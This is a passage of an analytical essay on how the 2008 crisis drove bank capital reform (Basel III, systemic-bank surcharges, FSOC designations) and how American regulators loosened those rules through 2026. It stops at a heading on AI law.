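Central bankers and supervisors negotiated Basel III in private, on a subject few voters follow, and did not need 60 votes in the US Senate. Yet they did not tighten bank capital rules well before 2008, even though they should have been able to if reform needs a crisis only because legislatures are easy to block. By the summer of 2008 they were preparing narrower changes, mostly in response to the previous year's losses. They did not decide that banks in general needed more capital until after the collapse. This fits Coffee's view that regulators, like legislators, need a crisis before they reform.

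### How the Basel Committee makes rules

Central bank governors from the leading industrial countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. Its members decide by consensus, which makes agreement harder. A country that raises its requirements alone may put its banks at a disadvantage, so it wants the others to raise theirs too, while a country whose banks are short of capital has reason to hold out for a lower standard.

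The first agreement, Basel I, required banks from 1988 to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. For example, a $100 loan to a company counted as $100, and a $100 home loan as $50. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a chapter on British, American and Swiss history, connects this agreement to the Latin American debt crisis of 1982. When the US government asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund in 1983, Congress demanded a review of capital requirements for large American banks. It also worried that stricter rules would help their foreign competitors, which made an international standard attractive.

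The same chapter describes a partial exception from 1972, two years before Herstatt failed, when the European Commission drafted a law that would have regulated banks' solvency and liquidity as part of a common European banking market. The Commission lowered its ambitions after Britain, which preferred informal supervision, joined the Community. The law that passed in 1977 required "adequate" funds but set no minimum ratio.

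The committee proposed Basel II in 1999 and published it in 2004, four years before the collapse. It wanted capital requirements to match risk more closely, and it let large banks use their own models to measure that risk. It meant to keep the overall amount of capital about the same. But when American regulators tried out the rules on 26 banks in 2005, the banks' combined minimum requirement fell by more than 15%. The system the experts had agreed on risked lowering requirements for the largest banks. The regulators were alarmed enough to delay Basel II and add limits on how far requirements could fall.

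### Macroprudential ideas at the BIS

Some of the people best placed to influence the committee wanted a different approach. Andrew Crockett ran the BIS and chaired the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that governments had created after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In a September 2000 speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, he told bank supervisors that they paid too much attention to individual banks (Crockett, 2000).

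Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. An investor cares about the loss on the whole portfolio and can tolerate a few bad holdings. Supervisors should similarly accept that some banks will fail and concentrate on preventing many from failing together. Keeping each bank safe does not guarantee this, because a decision that is sensible for one bank can be harmful when all of them make it. If every bank lends less in a recession, the recession gets worse and more borrowers default.

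Crockett concluded that banks should build up their defences during booms, when risk is accumulating but looks low, and use them in bad years. He also concluded that supervisors should be stricter with firms whose failure would do more damage. They could start by watching those firms more closely. He thought requiring them to hold more capital would be "more complicated and controversial," partly because of worries about fair competition.

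In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), the BIS economist Claudio Borio argued that a firm's requirements should depend on how much it adds to the risk of the whole system, so that a large bank would need more capital than a small one with equally risky assets. The Swiss bank supervisor had already called for this.

Borio also thought that supervisors could learn to recognise dangerous booms. He and a colleague, Philip Lowe, had studied 38 banking crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. They looked for years when the ratio of credit to GDP was at least four percentage points above its trend and share prices were at least 40% above theirs. This combination appeared in the three years before 55% of the crises, with few false alarms.

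Both ideas later became part of Basel III, as an extra buffer for credit booms and a capital surcharge for the largest banks. Neither became a requirement in Basel II, although the Basel Committee, which has its secretariat at the BIS, was writing it in the same years. Crockett's speech suggests some reasons. Most supervisors still saw their job as protecting depositors, and tax authorities and accountants controlled some of the necessary tools. He observed that countries usually got these authorities to work together only "under pressure from events." *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, a paper written during the crisis, reports that earlier support for stricter rules in booms came mainly from a few academics, the United Nations and the BIS.

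As with Stern and Feldman's book, the banks had nothing to defeat, because the committee never proposed a capital surcharge before 2008.

### National rules from quieter years

Spain adopted a rule of the kind Crockett wanted. From July 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks set money aside according to their average loan losses over past business cycles, not just the losses they could already see. Suppose a bank loses €500 million on its loans in an average year. If it loses only €100 million in a boom year, it puts the other €400 million into a reserve. If it loses €1.5 billion in a bad year, it takes €1 billion out of the reserve.

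The Bank of Spain imposed this rule during a lending boom, using powers it already had. That is good evidence that a regulator can act against a boom without waiting for a crash. But the reserves were far too small to cover the losses from the property crash that followed, and in 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks. The Spanish example is therefore stronger evidence that some reform is possible in calm times than that large-scale reform is.

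The US leverage ratio is a less clear example. It compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without risk weights, so a bank cannot reduce the requirement by claiming its assets are safe. American regulators first set numerical minimums for it in 1981, before the Latin American debt crisis. They kept a leverage ratio when they adopted Basel I, and Congress gave it a role in the 1991 law on closing failing banks. However, two large bank failures in 1973 and 1974 had already made supervisors pay more attention to capital ratios, and the 1991 law came during the savings and loan crisis.

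American regulators kept the leverage ratio when they adopted Basel II, over the objections of large banks. In October 2006 Sheila Bair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation asked the world's bank supervisors to consider an international version. The Basel Committee did not take up the idea, even though Bair held an official position and was proposing a simple rule that already worked in the United States. The committee began to consider an international ratio two years later, during the financial crisis.

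Canada had also limited banks' assets relative to their capital since the early 1980s. In 1999 its regulator set a target for total capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets, compared with the Basel minimum of 8%. A national regulator could therefore exceed the international standard without a crisis, but persuading a dozen other countries to do the same was much harder.

### The plans of early 2008

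The committee began a review of liquidity supervision in December 2006, eight months before the crisis. It had also promised in 2004 to revisit what should count as capital. Most of its other plans date from the first year of the crisis.

In October 2007 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of large rich economies, asked the Financial Stability Forum to explain what had gone wrong and recommend changes. The Financial Stability Forum (2008) reported the following April. It wanted higher capital requirements in three places where banks had lost money:

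- securities made from bundles that other firms had already bundled once;
- risky credit products that banks held for trading;
- promises to lend to investment vehicles that banks had set up off their own balance sheets.

The Forum also called for new liquidity guidance by July and an international group of supervisors for each of the largest global firms by the end of the year. On derivatives, it only asked regulators to "encourage" firms to improve how they processed and settled trades.

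The Forum was much more cautious about the general level of capital. It wanted to start with "the timely implementation of Basel II," which many countries were just introducing. Supervisors would then watch its effects and decide whether banks needed more capital. The Forum said the tendency of finance to exaggerate booms and busts, Crockett's main concern, required "further study."

Nine days later the Basel Committee (2008) announced that it would make these changes. It was already planning a new charge for sudden losses on traded assets, to take effect in 2010. In July, Cornford (2008) wrote in *The FSF’s Agenda for Financial Reform* that the main features of the likely reform had emerged and that the financial industry was lobbying to influence them.

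In its official history, the Basel Committee claims that the need for a "fundamental strengthening" of Basel II was apparent before Lehman failed. It was apparent to some officials. In June 2008 the Swiss central bank called for a leverage ratio and higher capital for its two biggest banks, one of which, UBS, had already suffered enormous losses. But in its April 2008 announcement, the committee described repairs to Basel II and did not suggest that the basic minimum capital requirement was too low.

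### From repairs to a new standard

The aims of reform changed quickly after September 2008. On 9 October the Financial Stability Forum's *Follow-up Report on the Implementation of the FSF's April Recommendations* (2008) set the goal of a financial system with less borrowing. The leaders of the G20, a group that includes large developing economies, held their first summit in Washington on 15 November. Five days later the Basel Committee's *Comprehensive strategy to address the lessons of the banking crisis* (2008) expanded the April plans to include better-quality capital, buffers that banks could draw on in bad times, and possibly a leverage ratio. In March 2009 the Basel Committee (2009) announced that capital in the banking system had to rise.

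| Part of the reform | Position before September 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for securitisations and trading | Committee had promised higher requirements | Adopted in July 2009 |
| Liquidity | Committee was finishing guidance without fixed ratios | Two ratios, for 30 days and for the longer term |
| Quality of capital | Committee had promised longer-term work | Common equity became the main requirement |
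| General level of capital | Supervisors would monitor it | Common equity requirement rose from 2% to 7% |
| Leverage ratio | Some national rules | International trial at 3% |
| Buffer for credit booms | Forum wanted further study | Up to 2.5% |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | Proposed in BIS papers and by the Swiss supervisor | 1% to 3.5% |

The changes in the first row would almost certainly have happened without the collapse. The liquidity guidance came out the month Lehman failed, so the committee had finished most of the work beforehand. Fixed liquidity ratios are more doubtful, because the committee had discussed liquidity since the 1980s without agreeing on a standard.

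The increase in the general level of capital depended most on what happened after August 2008. The committee might have concluded later that an increase was needed, since it expected the first data on the effects of Basel II at the end of that year. But that autumn, governments in several countries had to put public money into large banks, which made it much harder to argue that existing minimums were high enough. Investors also stopped trusting capital ratios such as Lehman's. A few days before it failed, the bank had estimated its main ratio at about 11%, well above the minimum.

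In April 2009 the G20 leaders met in London, replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board, and agreed to extend oversight to all systemically important firms, markets and products. They promised to raise the quantity and quality of bank capital once the economy had recovered. At Pittsburgh that September they asked the committee for new capital rules by the end of 2010 and called for stricter standards for firms whose failure would be most costly.

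These promises made it harder for any one country to hold out, because its head of government had signed them. Basel II had taken almost six years to prepare, while Basel III took 25 months from the committee's November 2008 strategy to the published text. Over the same period the committee grew from 13 countries to 27 members, which would normally slow consensus.

The Basel Committee's members disagreed about how much capital to require. The United States, Britain and Switzerland wanted higher requirements than Germany and France, which also wanted more time to phase them in. The members reached an agreement on 12 September 2010. The 2008 collapse had shifted the dispute between countries from whether to raise capital requirements to how much and how fast.

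Walter James's *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* offers evidence that regulators' beliefs matter, not only outside pressure. It uses documents and 17 interviews to compare how American regulators treated banks and asset managers after 2008. Bank regulators came to see the system as prone to instability, and many of their rules went further than Basel III required. Asset managers faced fairly light rules until 2015, despite being in the same country and having been through the same crisis, so the collapse was not enough by itself to produce strict rules. James's explanation is partly circular, though, because his measure of regulators' beliefs includes which policies they favoured.

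### What the new ratios meant for a bank

The old rules required a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets to hold total capital of 8%, or $80 billion. Only a quarter of that had to be common equity, which is the money ordinary shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. According to BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the new agreement raised the common equity minimum from 2% to 4.5% and added a "conservation buffer" of 2.5%.

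| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | Common equity |
|---|---|---|
| Old minimum | 2% | $20 billion |
| Basel III minimum | 4.5% | $45 billion |
| Minimum plus conservation buffer | 7% | $70 billion |
| With the top surcharge for global banks | 10.5% | $105 billion |

A country can add up to 2.5%, or $25 billion for this bank, during a credit boom.

The table understates the change because the old 2% minimum applied before deductions for assets that may be worth little in a crisis, while the new minimum applies after them. Suppose $5 billion of the bank's original $20 billion consisted of expected tax savings from past losses, which have value only if the bank makes profits again. Under the new rules, only $15 billion would count toward the minimum.

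In another way, the table exaggerates the change, because it compares minimums rather than what banks held. Most large banks held more than 2% before the crisis, and many had raised new capital by 2010. The conservation buffer is also less strict than the minimum, because a bank may use it in a bad year, though it must then limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer.

The BIS timetable gave banks years to comply. The example bank would have had to hold $35 billion in January 2013, $45 billion in January 2015 and the full $70 billion only in January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman failed. The committee wanted banks to have time to build up capital from profits and new shares without cutting their lending. The delay also made the agreement easier for governments with weak banks to accept, and it left much of the work to be done after public attention had moved on.

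### How firms are designated

The Financial Stability Board published its first list of global systemically important banks in 2011. The method gives equal weight to five things: a bank's size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its cross-border business. A bank's score in each category depends on its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank with 3% of the total in every category would fall in the second of five "buckets" and have to hold an extra 1.5% of common equity. A bank with 5% in every category would fall in the fourth and have to hold an extra 2.5%.

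The top bucket, at 3.5%, has been empty since the beginning. It is meant to deter the largest banks from growing further, because they would have to hold more capital if they did. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news service, counts 29 banks on the list of November 2026, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket. The example bank would need $95 billion in that bucket. The Fed also uses its own scoring method, which gave JPMorgan double the international surcharge, according to Migliorato's *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (2025).

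The United States relies on judgement to designate firms that are not banks. Two-thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree, so a designation needs seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The council must find that a firm's distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Under its 2012 rules, the council first looked for firms with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied the likely candidates in detail. A firm could ask for a hearing before the final vote and go to court afterwards.

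In July 2013 the council designated AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. It added the insurers Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. AIG was an easy choice after its 2008 rescue, and GE Capital had relied on government guarantees to borrow during the crisis. Prudential had needed no comparable rescue, and its designation received exactly seven votes, with two members against. The council's insurance expert, Roy Woodall, argued that his colleagues had misunderstood how insurance companies get into trouble. All four firms had lost the designation by the end of 2018.

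Parts of this system had precedents. In 1984 the regulator of national banks told Congress that the government would not let the 11 largest banks fail. This amounted to a list of protected banks, but it imposed no extra requirements on them. GAO's advice in 1999 and Paulson's Blueprint would have given regulators more power over large firms outside banking. Crockett and Borio came closest to the international surcharge but did not propose a formula or a public list.

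The rescues of 2008 weakened a respectable argument against naming systemically important firms. Investors might have treated the list as a promise of rescue and lent to those firms too cheaply, which would have made them grow even larger. But by the end of 2008 investors had seen governments save large firms that no one had named in advance, so publishing a list changed their expectations much less than it would have in 2005, and the surcharge at least offset some of the listed firms' advantage in borrowing. This is a good reason to think designation needed the collapse more than the liquidity guidance did.

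### Countries without a banking collapse

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that governments acted on known financial risks only after a failure overcame political resistance. They add that the response worked best where it could use existing institutions, and that cooperation was easier because the crisis hurt every major economy at once.

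The point about institutions is convincing, but several of those institutions came out of earlier crises. The Basel Committee was formed after the Herstatt failure, and the BIS traces both the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum to the Asian crisis. Governments had a place to negotiate in 2008 because of these smaller shocks.

The point about shared suffering is weaker, because neither Canada nor Australia had a domestic disaster that discredited its banks or regulators. Neither had to put public capital into a major bank, although Australia guaranteed deposits and bank borrowing, and Canada bought mortgages from its banks so that they could keep lending.

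Canada and Australia nevertheless adopted Basel III faster than the agreement required. Canada expected its banks to meet the full 7% capital requirement from early 2013, six years ahead of the international timetable. Australia applied the 4.5% minimum without a phase-in in January 2013 and the full buffer in January 2016. In 2013 each country also named its systemically important banks, six in Canada and four in Australia, and set a 1% capital surcharge for them.

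A crisis abroad was enough for Australia and Canada, partly because both had taken part in the response from an early stage. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Report of the Financial Stability Forum on Enhancing Market and Institutional Resilience* (2008) notes that its governor was a member of the Forum, and Canada already sat on the Basel Committee. Australia joined the committee in 2009, before the new rules were settled. Singapore, another new member that had escaped a banking collapse, publicly supported the 2010 agreement within two days, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Supports Global Agreement On Higher Minimum Capital Standards* (2010).

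Basel III was also less costly for Canadian banks than for many European banks, because Canada already set higher targets than Basel II did. The new standard may even have benefited Canadian banks, because their competitors had to do more to comply. Australia had tightened its supervision after a domestic failure outside banking, the collapse of the insurer HIH in 2001.

But Australia also accepted a rule that suited it poorly. The new liquidity ratio required banks to hold large amounts of safe assets, and the Australian government had issued too few bonds for them to meet it. The Reserve Bank of Australia solved the problem by promising, for a fee, to lend to banks. Australia probably would not have chosen this rule based only on its own experience, so the international commitment clearly had some influence.

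The crisis did not produce agreement on every reform. In 2010 several European governments wanted the G20 to agree on a tax on banks to pay for rescues. Canada and Australia were among the leading opponents, arguing that their banks should not have to pay for a failure that had happened elsewhere. At its Toronto summit that June, the G20 left each country to decide for itself.

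## How the reforms fared as the crisis receded

Congress has repealed very little of the Dodd-Frank Act, but regulators have loosened many of the rules they wrote under it. Romano's prediction that crisis laws stay in force and accumulate has held up well for the statute. The detailed rules better fit Coffee's view that the industry weakens reforms once the public stops paying attention. In December 2026 the largest American banks still faced capital requirements several times as high as in 2007, but the Fed was about to vote on lowering them.

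### A slow start

Dodd-Frank left about 400 rules to regulators, many with deadlines. By June 2013, regulators had missed 175 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to *Turning a Blind Eye* (Wilmarth 2013). Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, blames a campaign by the financial industry. Its lobbyists pressed agencies to delay or weaken rules, its trade groups sued to overturn finished ones, and its allies in the House introduced bills to repeal parts of the act. Wilmarth also faults the Obama administration for giving the work a low priority.

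The outcome of the lawsuits often depended on the costs of the rules. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have let shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot, because the SEC had not properly weighed the rule's costs and benefits. Wilmarth argues that any such analysis of Dodd-Frank has to include the enormous cost of the crisis that the rules are meant to prevent. The benefit of preventing a crisis is hard to calculate, since nobody knows how much a single rule reduces the chance of another one.

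Regulators adopted the main capital rules in July 2013 and the Volcker rule that December, and both were fairly strict despite coming late. Coffee calls the limits on bankers' bonuses the clearest and most extreme case of retreat, because regulators wrote elaborate drafts but adopted none of them. Some of the agencies tried again in 2024 but did not finish.

The first important repeal came in December 2014, when Congress removed most of Blanche Lincoln's requirement that banks move derivatives trading into separate companies. Citigroup's lobbyists had helped draft the repeal's wording. Supporters attached the repeal to a spending bill needed to keep the government open, and President Obama signed it. Lincoln's provision had few powerful defenders left, because it had gone further than the Treasury wanted in 2010 and she had lost her Senate seat that November.

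### Firms that are not banks

The four firms that the Financial Stability Oversight Council had designated lost that status in different ways. GE Capital sold most of its lending businesses, and the council removed its designation in June 2016. That is arguably how designation should work, because a firm that could have damaged the financial system chose to become smaller.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation. She ruled that the council had broken its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. The council removed AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018.

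The judge's point about likelihood is a serious obstacle to macroprudential regulation. The council had asked how much damage would follow if MetLife were in distress. If it must first show that distress is likely, it will struggle to designate a healthy firm, and by the time a firm looks unhealthy, stricter rules may come too late. In 2006, for example, few analysts would have called AIG likely to fail.

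The council's approach has since changed with each administration. In 2019 it adopted an "activities-based" approach, under which it looks first for risky practices across many firms, asks existing regulators to deal with them, and designates a firm only if that fails. President Biden's appointees dropped this approach in 2023 but designated no firms. On 25 March 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury, the council voted unanimously to propose bringing back much of the 2019 approach. The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), expects the change to make the path to designation longer and narrower. Another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), notes that the council would have to compare costs with benefits and assess the likelihood of distress, as the MetLife judge had required. The council would also, for the first time, consider obstacles to economic growth when it looks for risks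 to stability.

Congress has not touched the power to designate, so a future council could use it again with seven votes.

### The law of 2018

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016. In June 2017 the House passed a bill to abolish the Volcker rule and orderly liquidation, with no Democratic votes. The Senate never voted on it, because Republicans were well short of the 60 votes they needed.

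The law that passed in May 2018 was much narrower. It raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the Fed's stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, though the Fed could still apply them to banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker rule. The Senate passed it 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus voting in favor.

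These two bills are a good test of Romano's ratchet. The difficulty of repealing a statute protected the core of Dodd-Frank even when its opponents controlled the government, but it didn't protect the threshold, partly because many supporters of reform, including Barney Frank and Coffee, also thought $50 billion was too low. Coffee thought the new level might be too high, however. The change mostly benefited regional banks, which could win over Democrats more easily than Wall Street could. In 2019 the Fed used its new discretion to relax the rules for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

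### Silicon Valley Bank

One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank in California, failed in March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets and served technology companies, most of whose deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank, where Frank was a director, failed that weekend, and First Republic followed on 1 May. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, count these as three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

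In its own review, the Fed blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers, slow supervisors and the looser rules adopted after 2018. Under the older rules, the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement and would have fallen short. Those rules might still have missed the main danger, because the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates, and the bank's problem was rising rates.

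Congress passed no major law in response to the bank failures. Some Democrats proposed restoring the $50 billion threshold. The Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to recover pay from the executives of failed banks, but the full Senate never took it up. Each party controlled one chamber of Congress, which made passing a law harder. The government had also guaranteed every deposit at the first two banks to fail, so few angry victims demanded a law. The Fed could tighten the rules for banks of this size without Congress, which made legislation seem less urgent.

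If the panic of 2023 counts as a financial crisis, it contradicts Romano's claim that each crisis brings a law. It is probably a borderline case, because the run ended within two months and no recession followed. It is more useful as evidence about how large a crisis must be to bring a law, since, like the rescues of LTCM and Bear Stearns, it frightened officials but did not lead Congress to tighten the rules for the firms involved.

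### The fight over the last Basel rules

The Basel Committee finished Basel III in December 2017, when it agreed on limits to how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, according to Banking Dive. It would also have made banks with more than $100 billion in assets subtract unrealised losses on many of their bonds from their capital. Work on the plan had begun before Silicon Valley Bank failed, but the failure strengthened the case for this rule because the bank had been able to ignore such losses.

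The banks responded by threatening to sue and running television advertisements during football games. They argued that higher requirements would make loans more expensive. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, offered to cut the increase for the biggest banks to 9%, but the agencies had not issued the new version when Donald Trump won the November election. Barr gave up the post early in 2025 but stayed on the Fed's board. Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 plan, replaced him as vice chair.

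Under Bowman the Fed moved from raising requirements to lowering them. In November 2025 regulators eased the leverage ratio for the largest banks. Barr dissented, warning that this would help those banks expand at the expense of smaller ones (Federal Reserve, 2025). Three more proposals followed on 19 March 2026, covering the remaining Basel rules, the surcharge for the largest banks, and the simpler requirements for other banks. The Fed's board approved them six to one, with Barr against.

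In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) estimated that the March proposals, together with planned changes to the stress tests, would cut the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8%. With the new leverage rule included, he put the cut for global systemically important banks at 6%, or $60 billion, in a slightly broader measure of capital. According to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, a Fed official's much smaller figure of $20–21 billion leaves out both the stress tests and the leverage rule.

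The combined effect of the changes matters because a bank must meet several capital requirements at once, and the highest one determines how much capital it needs. Suppose a bank needs $100 billion under the risk-based rules and $95 billion under the leverage ratio. Cutting the risk-based requirement to $90 billion reduces the capital it needs by only $5 billion, because the leverage ratio still requires $95 billion. If regulators have already cut the leverage requirement to $85 billion, the same cut reduces it by the full $10 billion. Regulators had defended the leverage change by citing the strength of the risk-based rules, and then proposed to weaken those rules.

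Barr counted more than 20 significant departures from Basel III in the American proposal. The international agreement uses a standard formula to set a minimum for the trading-risk capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. The American proposal dropped that minimum and used the same formula to set a maximum.

Barr also objected to a change in the surcharge. The Fed had expected banks' reliance on short-term funding, which can vanish in a panic, to make up about 20% of their scores, but it turned out to make up about 30%. The proposal would reduce the share to 20%. Barr argued that if banks rely more on such funding than the Fed expected, the danger is also greater, and the surcharge should reflect that.

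Supporters of the proposals see them as repairs. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, argued that they would remove overlapping requirements and match capital to actual risk. The Federal Reserve, in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), expects capital to fall only modestly and to stay substantially higher than before the crisis. The claim about the level seems right. The example bank in the previous section needed $20 billion of common equity under the old rules and $95 billion with JPMorgan's international surcharge. A cut of 4.8% would leave it needing about $90 billion.

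However, Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), a post by academic critics, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules. The reversal is also larger than the cut alone suggests, because three years earlier the same agencies had wanted a 19% increase. New appointees do not fully explain it, since Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, voted for both plans. In his *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), he said that "it has been almost two decades since the crisis."

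The March proposals would still apply one lesson of 2023 by making banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealised losses on many of their bonds. Barr supported that part.

On 30 September the Fed completed the stress test changes, again by six votes to one. It will average each bank's results over two years and ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The capital rules were not yet final on 1 December, when Bowman told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the Fed was also preparing to raise some of its size thresholds every five years, so that banks would not face stricter rules merely because of inflation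 and economic growth.

The retreat involves staffing as well as formal rules, because a smaller supervisory staff can check less, whatever the rules require. Barr said in March that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

### Asset managers and Europe

Public attention alone does not explain how strict the rules were. It fits American banking reasonably well, where rules were strictest soon after 2008 and weakened as memories faded. But the light rules that James found for asset managers, the companies that invest other people's money through mutual funds and similar products, became moderately strict from 2015, seven years after the collapse. In 2016, for example, the SEC limited how much of a mutual fund could be in assets that are hard to sell.

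James explains both cases by what regulators believed and who was pressing them. From 2017, new bank regulators arrived who had more faith in markets, some existing ones changed their minds, and the industry regained influence as the public lost interest. Regulators of asset managers faced little pressure from either side, so the rules tightened when the regulators' own views changed. Specialists can evidently tighten rules without much public attention if they already have the legal power. But the 2008 run on money market funds had helped put the dangers of investment funds on their agenda, so the crisis still contributed to this reform.

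Coffee argued in 2018 that Europe resisted reversal better than the United States because no single party controls it, so even a lobbyist who wins over the French or German government cannot count on changing the rules. Events since then support this argument only partly.

In 2013 the EU capped bankers' bonuses at one year's salary, or two with shareholders' approval. Britain left the EU in 2020 and abolished its cap in October 2023, while the EU kept its own. Coffee would expect this difference, since a British government with a majority can act alone. But Britain had opposed the cap from the start, so abolishing it did not reflect a change of opinion.

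The EU began applying most of the final Basel rules on bank capital in January 2025 but twice postponed the part on trading risk, to January 2027, largely because the United States had not acted. Barr's fear that a weak American version would start a "race to the bottom" therefore has some basis. Europe also had less to undo, because the divided politics that protect its existing rules also keep some new ones from passing. The European Commission proposed its own version of the Volcker rule in 2014, for example, but withdrew it after years of deadlock.

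### What lasted

| Reform | What happened to it | Who made the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight council and orderly liquidation | Still in force, though officials have never used orderly liquidation | Nobody |
| Clearing of standard derivatives | Still in force | Nobody, though banks moved some trades abroad |
| Higher bank capital | Mostly intact, with cuts under way | Regulators |
| Volcker rule | Still in force but looser | Regulators and Congress |
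| Stricter rules for mid-sized banks | Mostly gone below $250 billion | Congress, then the Fed |
| Designation of firms that are not banks | Power intact but unused | A court, then the council |
| Consumer bureau | Still exists, much weakened | The Trump administration and Congress |
| Separate companies for banks' derivatives | Mostly repealed | Congress |
| Limits on bonuses | Never adopted | Regulators |

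Romano's ratchet works best for the provisions at the top of the table, which only Congress could remove. Provisions that depended on a regulator continuing to use its powers fared worse. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the consumer bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and Congress almost halved the maximum the bureau could draw from the Fed. This protected income had been one of the bureau's main strengths in 2010.

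Clearing probably also lasted because many firms would now lose from a return to the old market. Clearing houses earn fees from clearing, and dealers have spent heavily on the systems it requires. This is Wall's point about firms that come to profit from existing rules. But Coffee notes that banks could trade swaps through foreign subsidiaries without guaranteeing the trades, an important gap because the CFTC considered those trades outside its authority.

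### Why crises recur

Coffee's cycle implies that weakened rules help bring on the next crash, which then makes reform possible again. *The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises*, by Calomiris and Jaremski (2024), cites some evidence linking looser rules to crashes. In 28 countries between 1973 and 2005, Graciela Kaminsky and Sergio Schmukler found that stock markets had larger booms and busts about three years after governments liberalised finance. In the longer run, markets became more stable, which suggests that investors and regulators needed time to learn. Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026) also examine this sequence in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*.

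Calomiris and Jaremski compare ten crises spread over two thousand years and trace them to four kinds of cause: political subsidies for risk, shifts in investors' appetite for it, unfamiliar markets, and fraud. They think crises persist because some of these causes are tied to things societies want, such as new opportunities and cheap mortgages. After each crash, politicians draw up reforms aimed at its immediate causes and promise that it will not happen again. Because the comparison covers only ten chosen cases, it classifies crises but does not test what causes them.

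Gorton and Zhang doubt that stricter enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. Using legal history and a simple economic model, they argue that lawmakers keep making the same two mistakes. The first is demanding openness from banks, because deposits work as money only while nobody feels the need to check what backs them. The second is trying to make each bank safe, which can push risk into firms that nobody regulates. Gorton and Zhang think the two great American successes, the national banking law of 1863 and deposit insurance in 1933, were largely luck. Congress passed the first to pay for the Civil War, and President Roosevelt accepted the second reluctantly.

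Gorton and Zhang's latest example is the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a constant value. Holders can rush to cash them in just as depositors can. Gorton and Zhang think the act repeats the old mistake of concentrating on each issuer's safety. Congress passed this major financial law without a banking crisis under way, and much of the industry it regulates wanted it, which fits the pattern of earlier laws from calm years.

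### Keeping a rule and making one

The later weakening of the reforms is indirect evidence that they needed a crisis to pass. A law should be easier to keep than to pass, because its opponents have to win a vote instead of merely blocking one. If the industry could get a law loosened in a quiet year, it could probably have stopped Congress from passing that law in a quiet year. For example, Congress repealed Lincoln's provision in 2014 with little public protest, and it is hard to imagine the same Congress adopting it.

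The argument is weaker for rules that regulators control. The Fed's board needs the same majority to lower a capital requirement as to raise it, so loosening such a rule does not face the same obstacles as repealing a law. Most of the erosion happened in rules of this kind.

Party control changed as well as attention. The largest rollbacks began under President Trump, in 2017 and 2025, so party control explains much of their timing. It does not explain why Obama signed the 2014 repeal, why seventeen members of the Democratic caucus voted for the 2018 law, or why regulators appointed by Biden retreated from their own capital plan in 2024. Officials may also have learned that some of the rules cost more than they were worth.

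The years 2021 and 2022 come closest to separating the effect of party control from that of attention. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, no bank was in serious trouble, and Congress neither restored the old threshold nor passed any other major tightening of bank regulation. This fits the view that reform needs attention as well as a friendly majority. But the Democrats had only 50 Senate seats, ten short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and several of their senators had voted to raise the threshold in 2018.

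## What has moved AI law so far

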